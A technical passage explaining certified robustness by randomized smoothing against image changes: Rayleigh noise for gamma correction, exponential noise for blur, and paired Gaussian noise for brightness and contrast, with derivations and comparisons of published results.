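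Muravev and Petiushko still had to pick a scale. They tried σ = 0.849, which sets the median of the noise to 1, and σ = 0.798, which sets the mean to 1. They compared one smoothed network per setting on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes). The median version got better certificates, and they used it from then on. The comparison is weak evidence for either choice, because the two settings differ by a fixed gamma factor of 0.94 and, with one network per setting, random variation in training could also produce a gap.

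The logarithmic scale shows what kind of noise this is. If β is a Rayleigh variable, then β²/(2σ²) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Call that variable E. Taking logarithms,

log β = ½ · log E + log(σ√2).

The variable −log E follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail towards large values. So log β follows a reversed Gumbel distribution, with its long tail towards small values. Changing σ shifts this distribution without changing its shape, so the standard deviation is always π/(2√6), or about 0.64.

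The factor ½ in front of log E comes from the square in the Rayleigh formula. Replacing the square with a general power k gives the Weibull distribution, with F(z) = 1 − exp( −(z/λ)^k ). According to the MathWorks documentation, the logarithm of a Weibull variable has an extreme-value distribution whose location depends only on the scale λ and whose width is 1/k. Changing the shape k therefore adjusts the width, which is fixed for Rayleigh noise.

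The proof carries over with hardly a change. The density ratio becomes γ^(−k) · exp( (1 − γ^(−k)) · (z/λ)^k ), which again rises steadily for γ > 1 and falls for γ < 1. The limits are

γ₁ = ( log pA / log 0.5 )^(1/k),  γ₂ = ( log(1 − pA) / log 0.5 )^(1/k).

Rayleigh noise is the Weibull distribution with shape k = 2. At pA = 0.9, a shape of 4 narrows the certified interval to 0.62 to 1.35, and a shape of 1 (exponential noise) widens it to 0.15 to 3.32. Wider noise also makes a given pA harder to reach. Muravev and Petiushko list a family of multiplicative distributions with adjustable variance as a goal for further research, and the Weibull family seems to meet it.

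### Rayleigh noise against a Gaussian on the logarithm

To compare shapes fairly, we give all the distributions a median of 1 and the same standard deviation in log γ, 0.64. The table lists the certified intervals. Inverse Rayleigh noise has the distribution of 1/β, where β is Rayleigh-distributed, so its limits are the reciprocals of the Rayleigh limits in the opposite order.

| pA | Rayleigh | Log-Gaussian | Inverse Rayleigh |
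|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.85 to 1.18 | 0.87 to 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.52 | 0.58 to 1.72 | 0.66 to 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.44 to 2.27 | 0.55 to 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 to 2.58 | 0.22 to 4.45 | 0.39 to 8.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 to 3.16 | 0.14 to 7.25 | 0.32 to 26.3 |

When pA is above about 0.72, Rayleigh noise certifies a wider range of gamma factors below 1 than Gaussian noise does, but a narrower range above 1. At lower pA, Gaussian noise is slightly better on both sides of 1.

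The tails of the distribution explain the pattern. With a median of 1, a Rayleigh factor exceeds z with probability 2^(−z²). About 4.2% of the random factors lie below 1/4, but only one in 65,536 lies above 4. The vote therefore includes many strongly brightened copies and almost no strongly darkened ones, so the certificate extends far toward brightening but not toward darkening.

Assuming equal pA favors the Gaussian, though. At this spread, one log-Gaussian factor in a hundred exceeds 4.45, and a factor of 4.45 darkens mid-grey to 0.05. If the network fails on copies this dark, its pA will be lower under Gaussian noise than under Rayleigh noise, and the two entries in a row of the table will not be comparable.

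Which side of 1 matters also depends on whether we certify the clean image or the altered one. Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images, but a deployed system certifies the altered image it receives. Undoing an attacker's factor of γ takes a factor of 1/γ, so a certificate of 0.39 to 1.82 on the received image covers attacks with factors from 0.55 to 2.56. Rayleigh noise gives more protection against brightening when we certify the clean image, but more against darkening when we certify the received one.

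### The experiments

Muravev and Petiushko trained their base classifiers on images altered by gamma correction, since smoothing works best on a network that already classifies such images well. All the networks were ResNets, a standard design for image classification, and the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. Most of the experiments ignore rounding, and their certificates allow an error rate of α = 0.001.

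One experiment measured how much robustness smoothing adds to such training. It compared an ordinary network, a network trained with random gamma factors, and a smoothed version of the latter. For each test image, the researchers moved γ away from 1, mostly in steps of 0.01, until the classifier made a mistake. The smoothed classifier was about as robust as the same network without smoothing, so nearly all of the robustness came from the training, while smoothing made it possible to prove it. Because the search can miss mistakes between steps, it may somewhat overstate the robustness of all three classifiers.

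Muravev and Petiushko used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 to compare Rayleigh noise with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise on the natural logarithm of γ. They centred the three alternatives at 0 and tried each at several widths. They followed the training protocol of Li and colleagues, which includes a penalty for giving different predictions on different random copies of one image, and ran certification on 500 random test images with 100,000 copies of each. Rayleigh noise beat all three alternatives for small gamma factors but not for large ones, and they conclude that no conventional distribution consistently outperforms it.

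Part of Rayleigh noise's advantage at small factors in the experiment would appear even if gamma correction had no effect on the network. If a classifier's output does not depend on γ, all 100,000 copies agree. With the common log-spread of 0.64, Rayleigh noise then certifies factors down to 0.010, Laplace noise to 0.018, Gaussian noise to 0.087 and uniform noise only to 0.33. For factors above 1, which darken the image, Rayleigh noise certifies only up to 3.7, compared with 11.5 for Gaussian noise and 56 for Laplace noise.

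Wider rival distributions could close the gap, but a Gaussian would need a log-spread of about 1.2 to certify down to 0.010 with the same number of copies. One in twenty of its random factors would then exceed 7, which makes mid-grey almost black. Because Rayleigh noise is asymmetric, it covers the bright side as widely without requiring the network to recognize nearly black pictures.

### How close the networks came to invariance

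The ImageNet interval of 0.100 to 2.68 is the sampling limit already calculated for 1,000 copies, and the certified accuracy of 0.63 is the share of images for which a ResNet-50 labelled every copy correctly. When all n copies agree, the lower bound satisfies log pA = (log α)/n, and the lower gamma limit becomes

γ₁ = √( log α / (n · log 0.5) ),

which for α = 0.001 is 3.16/√n.

With 100,000 unanimous copies, the same formulas would give 0.010 to 3.72. The bright limit changes by a factor of ten and the dark limit by less than a factor of 1.4, although the network is the same.

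On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached a certified accuracy of 0.81 on the interval from 0.154 to 2.44, also with 1,000 copies. Certifying that interval requires at least 995 correct copies out of 1,000, so 81% of the images had at most five wrong copies.

One would expect these votes from networks that have learned to ignore gamma correction almost entirely, at least over the factors that Rayleigh noise usually produces. A standard ResNet-50 that Fischer and colleagues used classifies 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. If the gamma-trained network was similarly accurate, about five in six of the pictures it could recognize got a perfect vote. The rest may still be fairly robust, since a single misclassified copy excludes a picture from the 63%.

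If a network ignored γ, its curve under inverse Rayleigh noise would be the mirror image of its Rayleigh curve on a logarithmic axis. Muravev and Petiushko tested both distributions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110. As expected, inverse Rayleigh noise gave better certificates for large factors, but these were worse than the certificates Rayleigh noise gave for the corresponding small factors. The sampling limit cannot account for this asymmetry, which shows that the network was only nearly invariant to gamma correction.

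Their explanation is that gamma correction is asymmetric. A factor of 10 takes a pixel of 0.5 to 0.001, which is nearly black, while a factor of 1/10 takes it to 0.933, still some way from white. Strong darkening therefore makes different images more alike than strong brightening does. Two pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 end up 0.006 apart after a factor of 10 and 0.038 apart after a factor of 1/10. The classifier makes more mistakes on the dark copies because the differences it relies on are smaller.

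This argument applies to typical photographs with many mid-tones, but not necessarily to other images. In a snow scene, for example, pixels of 0.95 and 0.99 end up 0.31 apart after a factor of 10 and only 0.004 apart after a factor of 1/10, so the bright side would be the difficult one. It would be worth checking the argument on X-rays or scanned text before choosing the direction of the noise.

In later work, Korzh and colleagues report a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 0.66 for factors from 1 to 2, against 0.54 for the Rayleigh method, and 0.66 against 0.61 for factors from 0.5 to 1. The 0.54 is hard to reconcile with the original 0.63, because the original interval contains the range from 1 to 2, and narrowing the range cannot lower a classifier's certified accuracy. The two papers presumably certified different networks, so the margin may be due as much to training as to the certification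 method.

### Pictures stored in 8 bits

All these results assume that two gamma corrections combine exactly into one. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and with this rounding the corrections no longer combine exactly. Suppose an attacker applies γ = 2 and saves the picture, and smoothing then draws β = 0.5. The total factor is 1, so every pixel should return to its original level. But levels 26, 27, 28 and 29 all become level 3 after the first step and level 28 after the second. Levels 1 to 11 become 0 and stay there.

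Muravev and Petiushko define the conversion error as the difference between the picture after both steps and the picture after one combined step. They found it too large to ignore, and dealt with it by smoothing twice, a construction they took from Fischer and colleagues:

1. Estimate a number E that the L2 length of the conversion error rarely exceeds.
2. Build an inner smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian pixel noise and keeps its label under any pixel change of length up to E.
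3. Use this inner classifier as the base classifier for Rayleigh smoothing over gamma factors.

The twice-rounded picture and the ideal one lie within E of each other, so the inner classifier gives them the same label. Its labels are therefore what they would be if the factors multiplied exactly, and the Rayleigh theorem applies.

For CIFAR-10, the estimates were E = 0.18 for attacks between 0.86 and 1.15, and E = 0.22 for attacks between 0.71 and 1.33. Spread over the 3,072 values of an image, this is about one brightness level per value. Even so, the protection takes a lot of computation because each random gamma factor now needs its own batch of noisy copies. Using 40 factors with 50 noisy copies each takes 2,000 runs of the network, and keeping the 1,000 factors of the earlier experiment would take 50,000.

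| Attack interval | Gamma factors | Noisy copies of each | α | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 to 1.15 | 20 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| 0.86 to 1.15 | 40 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The same kind of network had reached 0.81 on a far wider interval when rounding was ignored. Muravev and Petiushko attribute the weaker result to the small number of gamma factors and the need for a network that also withstands pixel noise.

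Accounting for errors also narrows the certified range considerably. They chose E so that it holds in 90% of cases, and subtracted the remaining 10%, along with the smaller statistical error rates, from the top-class probability. With α = 0.001, the deduction is 0.111. Even if an unlimited number of copies were all classified the same way, pA would be 0.889, which certifies only factors from 0.41 to 1.78.

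If all 40 votes agree, the lower bound is 0.84, the deduction reduces it to 0.73, and the interval is 0.67 to 1.38. With only 40 factors, a single dissenting vote shrinks the interval to 0.75 to 1.28, which is too short to cover the wider attack interval. By these formulas, the 13% in the table are the pictures that the inner classifier labeled correctly for all 40 gamma factors. A looser α of 0.01 allows one dissenting vote, which partly explains the rise to 20%.

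The deduction may also be too small for some pictures' certificates. The 10% is an average over both pictures and random factors, so a picture with unusually large rounding errors may exceed E much more often than one time in ten. Fischer and colleagues require E to hold for nearly all random parameters on a given picture, deduct only that small failure rate from the vote, and separately report the share of pictures that meet the requirement. This method is more careful, and the deduction from each vote is smaller.

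Muravev and Petiushko also tried a second multiplicative change, resizing a picture by some factor and then returning it to its original size, which makes it look less sharp. In theory the factors multiply, but the interpolation errors were too large for double smoothing to handle with acceptable accuracy on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They suggest that Rayleigh noise might suit this change because shrinking does more damage than enlarging, and Rayleigh noise tends to produce small factors. The gamma experiments give some reason to doubt this, because inverse Rayleigh noise tended to produce the more damaging gamma changes and did worse than Rayleigh noise.

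## Gaussian blur: a change that goes only one way

Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, in pixels, is the kernel radius. Li and colleagues use the square of this radius as the blur parameter α. Their strongest blur has α = 36, or a radius of 6 pixels. This blur removes fine texture from a photograph 224 pixels wide, and its radius is more than a fifth of the width of a 28-pixel handwritten digit.

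An attacker can brighten or darken an image with a gamma factor, but can only increase the parameter α of a Gaussian blur. Both the choice of noise and the proof can use this restriction.

### Why the squared radii add

Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, from slow changes across the whole frame to fine stripes. Blurring leaves each wave in place and weakens it. A wave with frequency ω, in cycles per pixel, keeps the fraction

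exp( −2π²α|ω|² )

of its strength. At α = 36, a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels loses half its strength, and one that repeats every 8 pixels shrinks by a factor of about 66,000.

A second blur with parameter β multiplies each wave by another such fraction. The exponents add, so the two blurs together equal a single blur with parameter α + β, which is how Li and colleagues prove that blur is additive. The squares of the kernel radii add, so radii of 3 and 4 pixels combine to 5 (9 + 16 = 25).

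Blurring with any α above zero weakens every wave except the constant one. Undoing a blur would require strengthening those waves, which no further blur can do. The parameter α therefore can't be negative, so the smoothing noise must come from a distribution on the non-negative numbers. This rules out ordinary Gaussian noise, because half of its draws would be negative.

The proof treats an image as continuous. Software samples the bell curve at whole pixels and cuts off its tails, so applying two blurs in a row only approximately equals the single combined blur. The certificates below do not account for this difference.

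### The exponential certificate

The exponential distribution with rate λ has density λ·exp(−λz) for z ≥ 0. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ. Most draws are small and a few are large, so most copies of the picture stay fairly sharp.

Suppose the attacker blurs the picture by α before smoothing adds its random amount. The total blur is now at least α, so the new density is zero between 0 and α. Beyond α, the ratio of new density to old is

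λ·exp(−λ(z − α)) / ( λ·exp(−λz) ) = exp(λα),

the same everywhere. The worst base classifier gives label A to every total blur below α, because those votes vanish after the attack. They use up 1 − exp(−λα) of its budget pA. It has to spend the rest where the ratio is exp(λα), so after the attack label A keeps

ξ(pA) = exp(λα) · ( pA − 1 + exp(−λα) ) = 1 − exp(λα) · (1 − pA).

The attack, in other words, can multiply the share of losing votes by exp(λα) at most. The smoothed label is safe until the losing share reaches one half, which gives

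radius = (1/λ) · log( 1 / (2(1 − pA)) ).

With a mean blur of 10 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 16.1, so the certificate covers every kernel radius up to about 4 pixels. If we also know a bound pB on the runner-up's probability, 1 − pA + pB replaces 2(1 − pA) in the formula, and the two probabilities affect the certified radius only through their difference, pA − pB.

Laplace noise is an exponential distribution mirrored around zero. Its radius formula is the same when its scale is 1/λ, but mirroring raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2. At equal variance, exponential noise therefore gives a radius √2 times larger, and it can be used because the attacker can move in only one direction.

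The certified radius is the distance from the exponential distribution's median, (log 2)/λ, to its pA-quantile, log(1/(1 − pA))/λ. No black-box certificate on the line can extend further than the distance between these two points of the noise distribution. Exponential noise reaches this limit, as do uniform noise on an interval starting at 0 and folded Gaussian noise, which is the absolute value of a Gaussian draw. For all three, the density ratio never falls as the blur increases, so a worst-case classifier always returns A up to some level of blur and another label beyond it.

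Real networks probably behave much like this with blur, since they recognize a picture until it gets too fuzzy. If so, the certificates should be nearly tight, and Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They certified 500 test images from each of three collections, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, using 100,000 copies of each image.

| Data | Blur range | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
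|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | α ≤ 36 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | α ≤ 16 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | α ≤ 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |

The attacks, which adapt to the classifier they target, reduced the smoothed classifiers' accuracy to within 2.2 percentage points of the guaranteed accuracy. This gap appears much smaller than the one for pixel noise, judging by Cohen and colleagues' attacks.

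### Equal variance or equal mean

The table compares the noise shapes by their radii at a standard deviation of 1, using Li and colleagues' formulas with pB = 1 − pA. Two-sided Gaussian noise appears only for reference.

| pA | Uniform | Gaussian | Folded Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
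| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 3.15 | 3.91 |

Exponential noise gives a larger radius than uniform noise only when pA is above about 0.85. Folded Gaussian noise gives the largest radius when pA is between about 0.82 and 0.90, and above that exponential noise does, by a growing margin. Li and colleagues conclude that exponential noise generally allows larger radii, but this is true only when the vote is lopsided.

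Equal variance is a slightly odd condition for noise that starts at zero. At a standard deviation of 1, exponential noise has a mean of 1, while uniform noise has a mean of 1.73, so it blurs the average copy 73% more. If we give both a mean of 1 instead, the uniform interval runs from 0 to 2. Write u for 2pA − 1, the winner's lead over all other labels together. The radii are then

uniform: u,  exponential: −log(1 − u).

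The second is larger for every u between 0 and 1. The exponential gives 0.51 compared with 0.40 at pA = 0.7, 1.61 compared with 0.80 at 0.9, and 3.91 compared with 0.98 at 0.99. It also does better than folded Gaussian noise throughout.

So the ranking of the distributions at moderate votes depends on whether we match them by variance or by mean. Variance is the usual choice because it suits noise centred on zero, where the mean is zero however much the noise degrades the copies. For blur, the mean seems the better measure of damage, although we can't predict a particular network's votes from either.

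### Does the vote stay the same?

Li and colleagues' assumption of an equal pA can be far off. For example, suppose a network recognizes a picture up to a blur of α = 16 and fails beyond that, and every distribution has a standard deviation of 10.

| Noise | pA | Median blur | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.80 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Folded Gaussian | 0.67 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Uniform | 0.46 | 17.3 | none |

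If pA were 0.8 for all three distributions, uniform noise would give the largest radius. But with this network, the correct class doesn't get a majority under uniform noise, because more than half of the copies are too blurred to recognize.

When all three distributions have a mean of 10, the same network gives a vote of about 0.80 under each, and the radii are 9.1, 7.5 and 6.0, in the order of the table. The votes agree partly by luck, since a network that failed at α = 10 would get a vote of 0.63 under exponential noise and only 0.50 under uniform noise.

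For any network with such a cut-off t, the certified radius is t minus the median of the noise, as long as the noise extends past t. At equal variance, exponential noise therefore gives the largest radius, because it has the lowest median. Narrower noise of any shape also gives a larger radius, and in theory one could shrink the noise until the radius was almost t. The sampling limit prevents this. For exponential noise, with 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 8.9 times the mean of the noise.

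The assumption could also fail in the other direction. A network trained only on heavily blurred pictures might do badly on sharp ones, and exponential noise produces more copies that are nearly sharp than the other distributions do. This seems unlikely to be a problem for a network trained on the same noise used for certification.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the three one-sided distributions with a standard deviation of 10 on MNIST and ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10, keeping all other training and certification settings the same. Exponential noise had the highest average certified radius on all three datasets, which they interpret as consistent with their theory.

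The result is good evidence that exponential noise is the practical choice for blur, but weaker evidence about why. With 100,000 copies and a standard deviation of 10, the sampling limit is 17.3 under uniform noise, 54.8 under folded Gaussian noise and 88.9 under exponential noise. As with gamma correction, exponential noise would give the largest certificate even for a classifier unaffected by the transformation. Uniform noise could not have certified α = 36 on ImageNet. Reporting pA for each distribution would have tested the equal-vote assumption.

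Another experiment on ImageNet varied the mean of the exponential noise in training and certification together. The last column shows the vote that the radius formula requires at α = 36.

| Mean blur | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy, α ≤ 36 | pA required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 0.986 |
| 20 | 53.2% | 48.4% | 0.917 |

Widening the noise lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 points between the first row and the last. The middle setting gives the best certified accuracy, but doubling its mean lowers that accuracy by only three points, so choosing a mean that is somewhat too large does little harm.

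When the smoothing distribution has a mean of 5, a picture is allowed fewer than 20 misclassified copies in 100,000, and a network with a sharp cut-off would have to recognize blurs up to 39.5. It would have met a blur that strong about once in 2,700 training draws. A score of exactly zero is still surprising, because the sampling limit is 44 and some of the 500 pictures must have been easy. With 10,000 copies, the limit would have been 33 and the score would automatically have been zero, but Li and colleagues state that they used 100,000 for transformations of this kind.

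Korzh and colleagues later compared three certification methods on ImageNet with exponential noise, for blur parameters from 1 to 4. Their own method and that of Li and colleagues both reached a certified accuracy of 0.59, while *GSmooth* got 0.0. The tie is expected, because the exponential radius is already the largest provable from pA alone, so a new black-box method can at best match it on the same votes. Korzh and colleagues' method scored slightly lower than Li and colleagues' on CIFAR-10 (74.2% against 75.4%) and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes (39.8% against 41.8%). Korzh and colleagues compute their bound numerically, which may account for some of the difference.

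The zero for *GSmooth* is harder to believe. Korzh and colleagues also list 0.0 for it on both CIFAR collections, but the original paper reports 67.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100 for Gaussian blur. These are slightly higher than the 63.6% and 21.0% it reports for Li and colleagues' method. The blur ranges and noise settings differ between the papers. I would attribute such a gap to a mismatch between the method and the noise chosen for it, and the zero should not be taken as a measure of what *GSmooth* can certify.

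*GSmooth* also compared noise shapes on zoom blur, which simulates a camera zooming during the exposure. Zoom blur has no exact composition rule, so the method trains a second network to approximate it and certifies the approximation, with an allowance for error. On average, uniform noise did better at small radii and exponential noise at large ones. The equal-variance table shows the same pattern, with uniform noise doing better when votes are close and then reaching its fixed maximum.

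### Lessons from noise in many dimensions

Most research on the shape of smoothing noise concerns noise added to pixels, where the attacker chooses a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) studied which noise is best for each way of measuring the attack. They found that, under a suitable definition of "optimal", the best level sets, the surfaces on which the noise density is constant, have the form of a Wulff crystal, a shape physicists use to describe how a crystal minimizes its surface energy. The crystal is a sphere for the ordinary L2 distance and a cube for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels.

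In their L1 experiments, uniform noise on a cube did better than Laplace noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 55% with uniform noise and 48% with Laplace noise at a distance of 0.5, and 25% and 14% at a distance of 4. On CIFAR-10, it was 22% and 4% at a distance of 3.5. For blur, however, uniform noise did worse than exponential noise in Li and colleagues' tests, so choosing noise by the L1 results would have meant picking the weaker of the two.

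The geometry does not carry over to a single parameter, because a cube and a sphere are both intervals on a line. The shape can then vary only in how quickly the density falls from its peak, which the theory of crystals does not determine.

Another result from the same paper does carry over to blur. Yang and colleagues consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric around zero and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. They prove that the L1 radius is then exactly the value that one coordinate of the noise stays below with probability pA. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise qualify. For blur, the attack has one direction and the noise need not be symmetric, so the distance from the median replaces the distance from zero. Log-concavity makes the density ratio rise steadily, and it holds for all three one-sided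 distributions. The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution is not log-concave, so its certificate may end before the quantile.

When a certificate uses only the vote shares, the largest per-pixel change it can cover at a useful accuracy provably shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, that square root is about 388. This limit does not apply to blur, because a blur has only one parameter, however many pixels it alters.

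*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lets the noise differ between dimensions by multiplying the noise in dimension i by a factor σᵢ, and can also add a fixed offset. If the original noise gives a radius of R at the observed vote, the new certificate covers every change δ for which the vector with entries δᵢ/σᵢ has length at most R. Suppose R = 1.28 and two pixels have factors of 0.25 and 1. The certificate then covers changes of up to 0.32 to the first pixel alone, or up to 1.28 to the second alone. The largest ball inside the certified region has radius 0.32, which is R times the smallest factor.

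The gain comes from putting little noise on pixels that matter to the classifier and more on the others, which can raise pA. Neural networks can choose the factors and offsets. Hong and colleagues report increases in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii over earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This increase is relative, so it may be small in absolute terms if the earlier accuracy was low.

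Blur alone has only one factor to choose, and choosing it is the same as choosing λ. Their word "asymmetric" refers to differences between dimensions, while exponential noise is asymmetric along a single dimension. The counterpart of the offset is a fixed amount added to every random blur. This moves the median and the quantile together and leaves the radius formula unchanged, much as rescaling Rayleigh noise leaves the gamma certificate unchanged. It is the same as blurring every picture once before smoothing, which helps only if the network's predictions are more consistent on the blurrier copies. Separate widths can be chosen when an attacker can combine blur with other changes, such as a brightness shift.

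### What a blur-proof classifier could still see

All these certificates end at a finite blur. An unlimited one would have to hold however large α grows. If the picture's edges wrap around or reflect, every wave except the constant one fades towards zero as α grows, leaving a flat field of the picture's mean colour. If software fills in black beyond the edges, the picture fades to black instead. On a picture 224 pixels wide with edges that wrap around, the slowest wave drops to 1% of its strength at a kernel radius of about 108 pixels.

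Now take a classifier that computes a continuous score s for each label, and suppose that blur never changes the score. Then s(x) equals the score of x after any amount of blur. Those blurred pictures approach the flat field, and by continuity their scores approach the score of the flat field. Hence

s(x) = s(mean colour of x).

The score can depend only on the average red, green and blue, so two photographs with the same averages get the same scores, whatever they show. For grey handwritten digits, it can depend only on a single number, roughly how much ink the digit uses. That might be enough to distinguish many 1s from 8s, but not to recognize digits in general.

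Subtracting the average brightness made the classifier invariant to every brightness shift and discarded only that average. Making a classifier invariant to every blur means discarding nearly everything except the average brightness. Exponential noise with a finite range avoids this loss because the classifier only has to handle blurs that leave the picture recognizable.

In theory, discontinuous scores can avoid this problem. Blur weakens each wave in a picture without moving its peaks, so the positions of the peaks, which contain a great deal of information about the picture, survive any finite blur. But they get harder to measure as the waves fade. After a blur of α = 36, a pattern of 8-pixel stripes with a strength of 0.1 has a strength of about 0.0000015. One step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file is 0.004, so rounding erases both the stripes and the information about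 their positions.

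## Brightness and contrast: two changes that interact

Gamma correction and blur each have one parameter. Brightness and contrast usually come as a pair of sliders, and the effect of one slider depends on where the other stands. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the pair adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies the result by e^k:

φ(x, (k, b)) = e^k · (x + b).

The order of the two steps matters. Doubling a pixel value of 0.3 and then adding 0.2 gives 0.8, but adding first and then doubling gives 1.0.

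### Composing the pair twice

Suppose the attacker applies (k₁, b₁) and smoothing then applies (k₂, b₂). After the attack a pixel has the value e^(k₁) · (x + b₁). Smoothing first adds b₂, and to move b₂ inside the bracket we have to divide it by the factor outside:

e^(k₁) · (x + b₁) + b₂ = e^(k₁) · ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂ ).

Multiplying by e^(k₂) completes the second change and gives the total parameters

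( k₁ + k₂,  b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂ ).

An attacker who doubles the contrast therefore halves every later brightness shift, measured on the original picture.

Let k₂ and b₂ be independent Gaussian draws with standard deviations σ and τ. The total parameters are then also Gaussian, centred at (k₁, b₁), with standard deviation σ in contrast and e^(−k₁) · τ in brightness. The attack therefore shifts the distribution and also changes its width in brightness, while the usual Gaussian radius covers only a shift.

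The formula adds the brightness shift before multiplying by the contrast factor, which keeps the total brightness shift Gaussian. With e^k · x + b instead, the total shift would be e^(k₂) · b₁ + b₂, which is not Gaussian because the random contrast multiplies the attacker's shift.

### A bridge between two Gaussians

Li and colleagues split the attack into two steps by introducing an intermediate Gaussian with the width of the attacked distribution and the centre of the original one.

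The first step changes only the width. A higher contrast (k > 0) narrows the brightness noise, so small shifts become more common and large ones rarer. The worst base classifier therefore gives label A to the large shifts and another label to the small ones. A lower contrast widens the noise, and the worst classifier then fails on the large shifts. If label A had probability pA before, it keeps at least

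- 2 · ( 1 − Φ( e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − pA/2) ) ) when k > 0,
- 2 · Φ( e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + pA)/2) ) − 1 when k ≤ 0.

Call this reduced probability p̃A. The second step moves the cloud without changing its width, which is the ordinary Gaussian problem in two dimensions. With the usual shortcut for the runner-up, the label is safe whenever

√( (k/σ)² + (b / (e^(−k) · τ))² ) < Φ⁻¹(p̃A).

The certified region would be an ellipse if the width and p̃A were fixed, but both depend on k, so the region is lopsided.

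With pA = 0.95, both noise scales 0.4 and k = 0.2, which raises the contrast by 22%, the first step reduces 0.95 to 0.939, and Φ⁻¹(0.939) is 1.55. The contrast change contributes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which leaves √(1.55² − 0.5²) = 1.46 for brightness. The brightness noise has a spread of 0.4 · e^(−0.2) = 0.327, so the largest certified shift is about 1.46 · 0.327 = 0.48. The table shows the same calculation for other contrast changes.

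| k | Contrast factor | Reduced probability p̃A | Largest certified b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.811 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.891 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.939 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.925 | 0.28 |

Cutting the contrast by a third leaves no certificate, even with no brightness change. The wider distribution contains many large shifts that were rare in the original vote, so that vote gives little information about them.

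A user normally wants a guarantee for a rectangle of changes, with k between −k₀ and k₀ and b between −b₀ and b₀. Li and colleagues tighten the condition slightly by capping the brightness width at τ. The condition then becomes harder to satisfy as either change grows, so checking the two corners (k₀, b₀) and (−k₀, b₀) is enough. For k₀ = 0.2 in the example, this lowers the certified b₀ from 0.48 to 0.45.

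The interaction raises the pA needed for certification. To certify all k and b between −0.4 and 0.4 with noise scales of 0.4, this method needs a pA of about 0.991. If the two parameters combined by addition, 0.921 would be enough.

Part of that loss comes from the proof. The first step assumes a classifier that fails on a band of brightness shifts, and the second assumes one that fails on one side of a straight line. No single classifier is the worst case for both steps, so the combined bound is looser than necessary. The experiments are consistent with this. For brightness alone, where the Gaussian bound is tight, Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, and accuracy under their strongest attacks was 70.4%. For both changes, within ±40%, they certified 61.4%, and accuracy under attack was 68.4%. The gap grew from 0.4 to 7 percentage points. (Attacks reduced the ordinary network's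 accuracy to 18.4% for brightness alone and 0% for both changes.) Weak attacks could also produce such a gap, but the same attacks left almost none for brightness alone.

### Limiting how fast the vote can fall

General Lipschitz, the method of Korzh and colleagues, avoids the bridge by bounding how fast the vote can fall as the attacker moves along a path of parameters that starts at "no change".

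Let h be the share of copies with the correct label. As the attacker moves a little further, the density of each total parameter rises or falls at some relative rate. The base classifier whose vote changes fastest is the one that gives its label to the parameters with the highest rates until it has used up the share h. This is the Neyman-Pearson ordering again, applied to a very small step. It yields a speed limit with two factors, p(h), which depends on the current vote, and g(β), which depends on the position β on the path. Write ĝ for the total of g along the path, and ξ(h) for the integral of 1/p(h). (This ξ is a different function from the one in the general theorem.) The label is safe along the whole path if

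ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h).

The left side is the distance travelled, and the right side is the distance needed to bring the vote down to one half. For an additive parameter with Gaussian noise, ξ(h) is σ · Φ⁻¹(h), and the condition gives the familiar radius.

We can work out the rates for brightness and contrast from the composition rule. Let u and v be the random contrast and brightness draws. When the attacker moves b, the relative rate is e^k · v/τ². When the attacker moves k, it is

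u/σ² + 1 − v²/τ².

Without the interaction, the rate would have only the first term. The extra terms raise its standard deviation from 1/σ to √(1/σ² + 2), or from 2.5 to 2.9 when σ = 0.4. Because of the squared term, the rate no longer follows a bell curve, and a closed formula for the speed limit is hard to find.

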